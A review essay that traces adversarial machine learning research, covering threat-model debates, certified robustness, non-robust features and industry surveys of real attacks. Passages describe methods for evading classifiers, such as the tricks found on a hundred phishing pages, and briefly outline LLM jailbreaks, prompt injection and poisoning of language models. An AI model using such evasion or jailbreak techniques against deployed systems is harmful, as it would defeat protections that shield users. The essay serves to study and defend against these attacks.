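An attacker who needs only twenty successes, on any pictures, can make far fewer queries than the average suggests. The attacker can't know beforehand which pictures will take the fewest queries, but a simple rule for choosing them works well. For the query attack on CIFAR-10, the rule took 1.3 times as many queries as a perfect choice would have, while choosing at random took 3.86 times as many. Robust accuracy gives every picture the same weight, so it can't show how much an attacker gains by choosing easy ones.

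Evans then sorted the workshop's own 21 papers. Five weren't online, and seven were about building classifiers or about software. Of the remaining nine, six used the distance definition and three used the oracle definition. The sample is small and Evans sorted it alone, but the workshop was attached to one of the four main security conferences. By then, most of the people there who studied adversarial examples had adopted the image researchers' version of the problem.

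In the talk, Evans also put an attacker's probability of success at 2^−128 in cryptography, 2^−32 (about one in four billion) in system security, and 1, or at best one half, in adversarial machine learning. Proofs are compulsory in cryptography and common in system security, while in machine learning Evans asked only whether researchers were making progress. The comparison is a little harsh, since a network that misclassifies one ordinary photograph in twenty can't come anywhere near 2^−32 against an opponent. But that error rate is also a reason to doubt that any defence against small changes could make such a network secure.

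Evans used a defence from his own group to show how a definition can mislead researchers. If attackers can make only small changes, a defender can round off the colours or smooth the picture and check whether the network's answer changes much. A detector using this method, which the group called feature squeezing, caught 98.2% of attacks on MNIST and raised false alarms on fewer than 4% of ordinary digits. An attacker who knew about the detector and could make changes of any size succeeded up to 68% of the time. Evans called the claim that some such filter exists for every distance-limited attack a vacuous conjecture. The claim may well be true, but real attackers have no reason to respect the limit.

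### Defences without an attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all used the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen test image, changes it by at most ε, and wins if the network misclassifies it. Gilmer and colleagues called such rules toy games with no connection to a specific security concern. They exempted earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from this criticism, and agreed with Biggio and Roli that the newer research had developed mostly without contact with it.

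They proposed sorting attackers by what they can submit.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A changed version of a given input that nobody can tell from the original | None found |
| Any changed version that keeps the original's content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks normal to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards are watching |
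| Any input that carries a required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A mask that unlocks a stolen phone |

The first row matters most because it is closest to the rules in the defence papers. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make an unnoticeable change, and didn't find one. People who stream boxing matches illegally, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it is easier to deny or takes longer to discover, but they can use an obvious one if that fails.

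Critics also found the examples in defence papers unconvincing. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Forging the amount on a cheque so that a machine misreads it achieves little if a bank clerk later looks at the picture. Someone trying to get past both a face-recognition system and a guard would rather wear a good prosthetic mask than printed glasses that fool only the system.

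Gilmer and colleagues suggested a simple check, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the network misclassifies one. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for the same design with ordinary training. The attacker would need about 8 tries on average against the defended network and about 21 against the undefended one.

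They also tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the strongest defence of the time. When the attacker could change the background freely but had to keep the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, with no knowledge of the network and a median of six tries. This is probably the most damaging result in the paper, since a filter for forbidden pictures would face this kind of attacker. It doesn't contradict what Mądry and colleagues reported, because they never claimed robustness to changes that large.

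Goodfellow disagreed with the co-authors about the test set attack, and the paper records the disagreement. In Goodfellow's view, the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds an error in one step on most undefended networks, although the points it finds take up no volume in the input space. A rare mistake on an ordinary photograph may be harder to exploit.

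Goodfellow added that a defender should estimate how often attacks happen. If a defended network loses *a* percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *b* points on attacked ones, it makes fewer mistakes overall once the share of attacked inputs exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). For the CIFAR-10 networks above, *a* is 7.9 and *b* is about 45.8, so the defended network is better only if more than about 15% of its inputs are attacks. Goodfellow put the figure at 7.1% for one ImageNet defence. Measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit, though, because a stronger attack may lower it, as Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed for the ImageNet defence within a few months.

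### A toy problem on purpose

In the keynote at the same workshop as Evans, Goodfellow accepted most of the criticism. Goodfellow called the game of changing an image within a norm a toy and "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to work with. Goodfellow agreed that the game didn't model a current security problem and that real attacks would fall outside the norm.

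Goodfellow also argued that the aim was to test a network on as many unfamiliar inputs as possible without new human labels, not to make changes nobody could see. He therefore wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing what an image shows. If that was the aim, Gilmer's search for an attacker who needs invisible changes does not address the original purpose, but it is still a fair criticism of the many papers that did claim to improve security.

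By Goodfellow's own account, the toy problem had so far been disappointing. The hope was that something simple, perhaps networks that estimate their own uncertainty, would solve it and also work on inputs that are hard to test. Instead, the best defences were trained directly on the measure used to test them, and they stopped working outside it. For example, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues failed when attackers limited the total change to the image instead of the largest change to any pixel.

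In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, Mądry and Papernot, defend the norm more confidently. They agree that robustness to small changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, but argue that a network which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. An attacker who may do anything that preserves a picture's content may also make tiny changes to it, so accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than accuracy against tiny changes alone. On this argument, the norm is a minimal first test that a network has to pass before harder tests are worth running.

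The new framing works best for digital images and an attacker who knows the network. Šrndić and Laskov's PDF experiments showed that a system can fail an abstract test based on attacks that no real attacker could carry out. Accuracy against a fully informed attacker could also be far too pessimistic a measure for a company that keeps its network secret and limits queries.

Another argument for studying adversarial examples doesn't depend on an attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers may want to know its worst case even if they don't believe anybody would try to make it crash. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that few people would profit from fooling such cars, so this is probably the better reason for studying altered road signs. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues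 that it is, because ℓp robustness is a minimal requirement for safe use and proofs end the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence.

### Patterns that predict but don't last

Researchers also used worst-case robustness to investigate what networks learn. Ilyas, Santurkar, Mądry and colleagues at MIT proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (NeurIPS 2019) that adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data.

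Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function g that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·g(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. For example, the shape of an animal's ears might give an average of 0.6 that the attacker can lower by only 0.1, so it is robust. A faint texture spread over thousands of pixels might give 0.9, which makes it the better predictor, but if the attacker can lower it by 1.5, the average becomes −0.6. Ilyas and colleagues call this a non-robust feature, and ordinary training does not discourage a model from using it.

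Their main experiment tested whether such features exist in ordinary photographs. For each CIFAR-10 training image, such as a dog, they picked another class at random, such as "cat". They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then relabelled it "cat". To a person, the images in the resulting training set look mislabelled. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

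The new network classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with 95% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. The visible dog had no systematic connection with the label "cat", so the new network must have learned the faint pattern that the attack added, and that pattern must also occur in real photographs of cats. When each class instead always received the label of the next class on the list, the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer, but the network still got about 44% right.

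The result offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between models. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophy paper, points out that networks with different designs and training sets can all learn these patterns because the patterns carry real information about the label. It also describes a study in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a computer would give to an adversarial image, so the patterns may not be completely invisible to people.

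If adversarial training makes a network give up patterns that predict the label, that would explain part of the accuracy that robust networks lose on unaltered images.

Security researchers had already seen useful but easily changed features in simpler models. The word "meeting" suggests legitimate mail, and a PDF with no fonts is more likely to be malware, but an attacker can change either feature with almost no effort. The conserved features of Tong and colleagues, which an attacker can't change without breaking the malware, are close to what Ilyas and colleagues call robust features. However, Tong's group derived them from what malware has to do, while Ilyas's group derived theirs from a mathematical norm.

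The experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) shows that some adversarial changes carry predictive patterns, which is a narrower claim than the title suggests. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed others that carried none, and networks trained on those learned nothing useful about real images. The explanation is still in dispute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

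### Noise and a guaranteed radius

The proofs of Wong and Kolter didn't work on images of ImageNet size. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), by Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues, introduced a method that did, and appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. It adapted differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics so that no single person's record has much effect on the result, by treating an image's pixels like the records. The network adds random noise, processes the same image many times and averages its scores for each class, so a small change to the pixels can move the averages only by a known amount. If the leading class is far enough ahead, no change within the allowed size can alter the answer, even if it comes from an attack that nobody has invented yet.

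Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, which appeared at ICML, kept the noise and dropped the privacy theory. They start with any classifier f and build a smoothed one from it. The smoothed classifier adds random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the image, asks f for a label, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the label that f gives most often. That answer can't change for any altered image whose Euclidean distance from the original is less than

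R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is a lower limit on how often f gives the most common label, and p_B is an upper limit on how often it gives any one other label. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and f classifies at least 90% of the noisy copies as "dog" and at most 10% as any other label. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

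The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image, and altering the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "dog", the worst for the defender has a straight boundary at right angles to the move. For that classifier, the move reduces the dog's position on the bell curve from 1.28 to 1.28 − d/σ. With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 leaves 0.68, so 75% of the copies are still labelled "dog", and a move of 0.64 leaves 0, or exactly half. Every other such classifier does at least as well, so "dog" wins everywhere inside that distance. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, whereas Lécuyer's guarantee had been much smaller than necessary.

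The proof makes no assumptions about f, so f can be a network of any size. The paper reports results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Noise level σ | Correct on unaltered images | Certified radius | Correct, with a guarantee at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Because Cohen and colleagues estimate the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.1% per image. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds. Even if all the copies get the same label, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Answering without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then declined to answer for 12% of images.

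These certified distances are small. A radius of 0.64 lets an attacker change one colour value by 163 of its 255 steps, or all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by less than half a step each. Changing every value in such a photograph by 8 steps, the limit that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, would be a distance of about 12. A network could therefore have an excellent certificate and still fail the standard benchmark.

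Researchers have since built many variants of smoothing. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes some that certify regions of other shapes, and a series of results on the limits of smoothing. Goodfellow's objection to earlier proofs, that each applies only to its own norm, also holds for the proof by Cohen and colleagues. The move from a security conference to ICML didn't cause this limitation, because Lécuyer's paper had already limited the attacker by a norm. Cohen and colleagues kept that description of the attacker and improved the mathematics.

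### Real systems, then better toys

In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked whether the field had produced real attacks yet. Carlini was at Google, had published at both security and machine learning conferences, and had broken many of the field's defences. The talk distinguished research on how networks generalise, starting with Szegedy's paper, from a parallel line of research on security. Carlini judged example attacks by whether they contained new ideas, targeted a real system and had a realistic threat model. Several met only one or two of these conditions.

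Attacks on ad blockers met all three criteria. A website owner has an obvious reason to make an advertisement look like ordinary content to the blocker. Carlini also recommended studying content filters and malware detectors, because they break researchers' usual assumptions. An attacker on a content filter can send only a limited number of queries and doesn't know the network's design or how the service preprocesses images. An attacker on a malware detector can send almost no queries, and the size of the change, in any norm, doesn't matter. Biggio and Roli or Gilmer's group could have written much of this list, but Carlini had a different reason for it. By 2021, researchers were very good at generating adversarial examples, and they could discover the limits of their tools by attacking real systems. Carlini cared less about whether a defence was robust than about whether people learned something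 new from it.

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and a fourth researcher complained that the field had become too ambitious. By then, large language models (LLMs) had largely replaced image classifiers as the object of study. They argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, which weren't solved either. The paper, by researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, is in the 2026 ICML proceedings.

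Jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developer forbids, show how hard it is to define an attack. With images, the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog isn't an interesting attack, so researchers needed a rule, such as a maximum change ε, to keep the picture essentially the same. But a model should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the user types, so there is no natural limit on the input. Attackers can use role play, long conversations, or strings of gibberish, and in some studies they can retrain the model. Researchers also disagree about what counts as success, because "harmful" has no formal definition. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence the user just typed would produce harmful text without demonstrating a meaningful attack.

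The problems are harder to solve for language models because text is made of separate words. An attacker can change an image in tiny steps by following the gradient, but there are no such steps between words. When Rando and colleagues wrote, automated attacks on language models were so inefficient that people still found the best attacks by hand. This hurts defenders more than attackers. Adversarial training works on images because a program can find a nearly worst attack at every training step, whereas a defender who has only a collection of known jailbreaks can train only against those.

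Evaluation is also less reliable. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so researchers can't be sure of repeating an earlier experiment.

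Rando and colleagues extend the argument to five other areas, including poisoning and prompt injection (hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads). Part of their case on poisoning now looks too pessimistic. They thought rigorous experiments on leading models were infeasible because training one can cost millions of dollars. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues, again including Rando and Carlini, published well-defined poisoning experiments with a clear result, though these don't settle what happens in the largest models.

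In "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" (2025), Javier Rando and his colleagues discuss an objection that Gilmer's group might have made in 2018, that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security. They accept that attacks on real systems are valuable when the harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can define it precisely. For research that aims at understanding, though, they want a return to formal problems like the norm-bounded perturbations studied for images, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. They think developers may have made successful attacks rarer, but they see hardly any progress on withstanding the worst attack.

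The two papers give authors nearly the same advice. Gilmer and colleagues told them either to describe a realistic attacker or to give a reason other than security for studying small changes. Rando and colleagues tell them to state whether a paper is about real vulnerabilities or scientific understanding, and ask reviewers to judge it accordingly. They argue that the formal problems are worth keeping because researchers who can't solve the carefully limited version have little hope of solving the open-ended one. Goodfellow had hoped in 2014 that solving the small problem would help with the large one, but nobody has yet solved the small one for images.

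## 2020–2026: what practitioners reported

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had to reason about what attackers would plausibly do. From 2020 on, several groups asked people who run machine learning systems what attackers had done to those systems, and one group also examined a security company's records. Hardly any practitioners reported the kind of attack published at deep learning conferences, but many had seen people get past a model by simpler means.

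### Interviews and surveys

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews conducted for Microsoft at 28 organisations. At each one, the interviewers spoke to a developer who built models and to whoever was responsible for security. None of the organisations was a start-up, 18 had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, health care, finance and government.

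Each organisation named the attack that would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing (copying a model by querying it), and two chose adversarial examples. The printed counts for all the attacks add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, so at least one must be wrong. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. The ranking is weak evidence about which attacks matter, because only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject. Of the 25 that answered a question about defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. One security analyst worried more about malware and targeted fraudulent e-mails, and thought that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

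*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021), an online survey of people who build models, found low awareness of security among them. The title quotes a participant. Later papers give the survey's sample size as either 83 or 72.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), after two multinationals refused to take part. The participants drew their systems and marked where an attacker might strike. Thirteen mentioned ordinary security measures, such as passwords or encryption. Eight also did something that makes a model harder to attack, such as having a person check the data, though often not for that purpose. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. One of them, who worked in medicine, couldn't see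 what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model. A participant in cybersecurity, however, had seen plenty of criminals commit "semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI", though these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

Grosse, Bieringer, Biggio and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). Twenty-four of them (17.3%) said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems.

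| What the 24 practitioners described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attacks unrelated to machine learning, such as mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Five of 139 practitioners, or 3.6%, described an attack on machine learning, and that count may be too high. Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving cars that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third concerned job applicants who spammed a recruiting system to find out what worked. In the more detailed poisoning report, workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work.

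The count also leaves out at least one attack, which a participant described in answer to a different question. Users tested comments to learn what triggered a spam and abuse filter, then shared what they learned. This is Lowd and Meek's query attack, carried out manually by a group of people.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited through posters at a 2023 cybersecurity conference. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no detectable difference. But of the six statistical tests, only the one for a background in privacy would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple tests. The academic half of the study was a teaching experiment in which Carnegie Mellon University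 students solved puzzles that involved poisoning training data. The larger 2022 survey had also found that people who knew more about these attacks were more concerned about them. People who know less may underestimate the danger, or reading the research may lead people to overestimate it.

### Four layers at Facebook

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to tell. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) added three case studies from inside the industry. Its authors, who included Pierazzi and Meta's David Freeman, presented it in 2023 at SaTML, a new IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

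The first case is a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook. Research papers usually assume that a single classifier examines the picture and that the sender sees the result. At Facebook, the post has to get through four layers of defence.

- *Automation* checks whether a program is doing the posting. This layer also stops attacks that send many test queries in a short time.
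- *Access* checks whether the account is fake or stolen, since nobody can post without one.
- *Activity* checks how the account behaves, including how fast it acts and whom it contacts.
- *Application* checks the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech. The deep networks that researchers usually attack are in this layer.

The layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower posting limit. A spammer whose post fails doesn't learn which layer stopped it. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask the user to prove they are human, or wait. It may also treat two identical posts differently. Lowd and Meek's attacker, who needed thousands of test messages, would probably not get past the first layer.

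The activity layer relies on the economics of spam, much as the work of Dalvi and colleagues did in 2004. A single spam post earns almost nothing, so a spammer has to post far more than ordinary users do. A spammer who posts rarely and imitates an ordinary user may get through, but Apruzzese and colleagues accept this because such an attack is seldom profitable. They describe how the defence is arranged but give no figures for how much spam gets past all four layers, so the case doesn't show how well it works.

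### A hundred phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues then looked for adversarial examples among real attacks. They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that by August 2022 held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" found two reports, and searching for "adversarial machine learning" found six. Keyword searches miss incidents that people describe in other words, so Apruzzese's team also turned to a security company.

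The company sells a detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known sites to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to examine a screenshot of a page, for example to recognise a logo, and passes the page to a human analyst when the result is uncertain. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and the result was uncertain for 9,174. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest had uncertain results for other reasons, such as a new logo that wasn't in the training data.

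| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms, or a grid of forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text, such as a misspelling | 6 |
| Masking part of the image | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used cropping, blurring and stretching against text-recognition software for decades, and none of the tricks requires knowing the detector's gradient.

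Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attackers were probably guessing, but they admit that they can't prove it, because a finished image doesn't show how its maker chose the changes. Their sample also contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so it probably misses the most successful gradient attacks. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident verdict and never reached an analyst, and the researchers, judging by eye, could easily have missed a change too faint to see. Still, such attacks would have been difficult, because the attackers couldn't see inside the detector. To learn its verdict on a page, they had to buy the company's product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist.

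### A contest that counted queries

The third case is a 2021 contest organised by people who work on machine learning security in industry. Contestants had to edit the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same but got a phishing probability below 0.1 from each of seven detectors. They could see the probabilities but not the detectors. The contest ran for 42 days, and the organisers ranked contestants by number of successful evasions, then by fewest queries. Four teams evaded every detector with every page.

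| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

By the usual research measure, the winners' attack was the most efficient. But the winners were two scientists from the security company Kaspersky who finished on the last day, while one person working alone took third place in 12 days. Apruzzese and colleagues call this an eightfold difference in time, although nobody recorded the hours worked. If both winners worked for all 42 days, they spent 84 person-days, seven times as many as the third-place entrant. If they started only when they made their first submission, they spent about 22 person-days, less than twice as many.

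The public leaderboard also affected the results. Once the third-place contestant had finished with 608 queries, everyone else knew they had to use fewer to win. The winners said they had considered using many queries to copy the detectors, but gave up the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. In a real attack, where query counts aren't scored, they might have copied the detectors. The fourth team made about 31 times as many queries as the winners, probably with a program that needed little attention. An attack takes queries, working time and expertise, and a contest or paper that scores only queries rewards people for using more of the other two.

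Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 malware contest in which the best defence stopped 77% of the altered programs that contestants submitted. The winning attackers got all of theirs past every detector, mainly by hiding the malware inside another program.

### How much access outsiders have

Gradient attacks may be rare because few outsiders are in a position to carry them out. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, tested this possibility for the six attacks that researchers study most: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) and attribute inference (finding out general properties of that data). They used published surveys of the research to work out what each attack requires, such as the ability to change training data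 or send queries. Between April and July 2023, they asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do to their systems. Most of the questions were about the systems rather than security, so practitioners could answer them without knowing any of the attacks.

Each of the six attacks was possible in at least one case, but some were rarely possible. Of the participants, 32.8% let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but gave them no access to the model or its training data, and 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all. In 4.1% of cases, an attacker could both see the model and choose its inputs, as the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues assumes. Evasion without access to the model was possible in 34.6% of cases.

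The survey also compared the number of queries that outsiders can send with the number that published attacks need.

| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
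| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The other 19.1% of participants didn't answer. Grosse and colleagues stress that most evasion papers assume a range of queries that few companies allow. This overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on every system that allows more. By the table's figures, an attack that needs 1,000 queries fits about 24% of the systems, and one that needs 100 fits about 29%. Reducing the number of queries well below 100 would add up to another 15 points. But Grosse and colleagues also point out that a company that now allows unlimited queries can easily set a limit.

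Poisoning shows a similar mismatch. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assume the attacker controls 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assume more. Only 6.6% of participants said outsiders could directly access their training data. However, about half took at least some of it from public sources, where outsiders might tamper with it. Recent attacks on language models have needed only a few hundred poisoned documents. Nearly half of participants (48.1%) also adapted models that others had trained, which might already contain backdoors.

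The accuracy of the answers depends on how well participants knew their own systems, and most of the companies were in Europe or North America. The researchers also left out people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the figures are of little use for judging chatbots. Even so, the survey offers an explanation for the small number of known incidents, which is that attackers can't reach the model in many companies, whatever they know or want.

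### Whether a robust model pays

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that such attacks are improbable in most businesses and that most companies shouldn't build robust models yet. They presented the argument at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics run by the computing societies AAAI and ACM. It starts from a simple comparison of costs. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, that a robust version gives up *z* of that accuracy, and that a share *p* of all inputs are attacks. Suppose also that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust one handles attacked inputs as well as any others, and that every mistake costs the same. The two models then do equally well when

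z = A · p.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust version is worth using only if it loses no more than 0.95 points, which means it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Most robust networks lose much more than that. The average loss on the RobustBench list is 7.59 points, so a robust network is worth using only if at least about 8% of all inputs are attacks. The true figure would be higher, because those networks are much less accurate on attacked images than on ordinary ones and cost more to train.

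The result is very different if mistakes don't all cost the same, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A bank can often recover money from an honest customer given a loan by mistake, but a fraudster may already have sent it abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same average network becomes worthwhile at an attack rate below 0.1% of inputs. So the calculation supports their advice for companies that lose little when someone fools their model, but may support the opposite for a bank.

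They also estimated the risk of each kind of attack at three levels of attacker knowledge. They rated attacks by someone who knows everything about the model as impractical, because anyone with that much access has easier ways to do harm. For example, someone who can break into a hospital's systems to alter a scan could change the patient's record instead. They thought that adding noise to the model's answers would largely deal with attacks that extract training data. The only attack they called realistic was evasion by an attacker with limited knowledge. These ratings are their own judgement, not measurements, and the most doubtful is their rating of poisoning as unrealistic. Their main remedy for poisoning is to sign each labelled example cryptographically so that later tampering can be detected, but this doesn't help if the data were already poisoned when the company collected them.

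To test their view, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mostly from a list of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Several were demonstrations by researchers rather than crimes. The clearest crime was in China, where fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked videos to pass a government face-recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. In another case, researchers found that they could get malware past an antivirus product by adding text that the product associated with harmless files. Raff and colleagues recognise this as the trick that spammers had used on mail filters by 2005, when Lowd and Meek wrote about it.

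The cases date from 2011 to 2021, so they can't show whether attacks have since become more common. The review leaves out attacks done entirely by hand, such as the one on Tay. That rule might also exclude most of the tricks on the hundred phishing pages.

### What a shortage of incidents can mean

The evidence that attackers don't compute gradients comes largely from people who were poorly placed to notice, so it is weak support for the view that research on gradient attacks is misdirected. Most of the organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed had no tools for protecting their models, and the security engineers mostly couldn't detect attacks on them. Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50, and the researchers discarded them as uninformative. Companies also have reasons to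 keep quiet, and 9 of the 24 people who reported a circumvention in 2022 gave no usable details, even anonymously. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that attacks on machine learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, but it cites earlier work for this and doesn't establish how frequent they are.

Under-reporting can't explain everything, though. The phishing study didn't rely on anyone's memory, and the many attacks it found were simple, which makes sense if attackers use the easiest method that works. This doesn't mean evasion is rare, since the applicants who spammed a recruiting system and the users who tested a comment filter were both doing it. Attackers who know the model and make tiny changes do seem to be rare, so the practitioners' evidence counts mainly against research that claims to protect real systems from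 them. It has little bearing on papers that study small changes to learn how networks work, and Raff and colleagues defend that research on those grounds.

Employees of the security company Sophos argued about this with Biggio on Twitter in July 2022, in an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. Konstantin Berlin, who led the company's AI team, said that computing an adversarial example isn't the expensive part of an attack. A criminal also needs a tool that produces many different attacks with no common mark, and Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them on a large scale. This counts against reusing one sequence of changes on many files, as Xu and colleagues did to save effort, because a vendor could search for that sequence. Biggio replied that the research had shown that some detectors, such as networks that read a file's raw bytes,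 are much less secure than others, and had never aimed to defeat a complete product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both were right, because Berlin was thinking of mass attacks and the research papers mostly describe subtle ones. A subtle attack may need to succeed only once, for example when a government wants to get one file into one network.

If attackers choose the easiest method, blocking one simple trick makes the next more attractive. Raff and colleagues expect that attacks on models will eventually become the easiest way into companies that improve only their ordinary security. They advise such companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and tell banks, governments and suppliers of widely used models to start now. Makers of antivirus software are in a similar position, because anyone can buy the product and take it apart at home.

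Defences also take a long time to develop, as the slow progress on CIFAR-10 suggests, so a company that waits until attackers change their methods might not have a robust model for years. But preparing early helps only if researchers prepare for the right attack. To protect their PDF detectors, Tong and colleagues had to know which features malware can't do without, and they could not have learned this from work on CIFAR-10.

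## 2013–2026: where the papers are published

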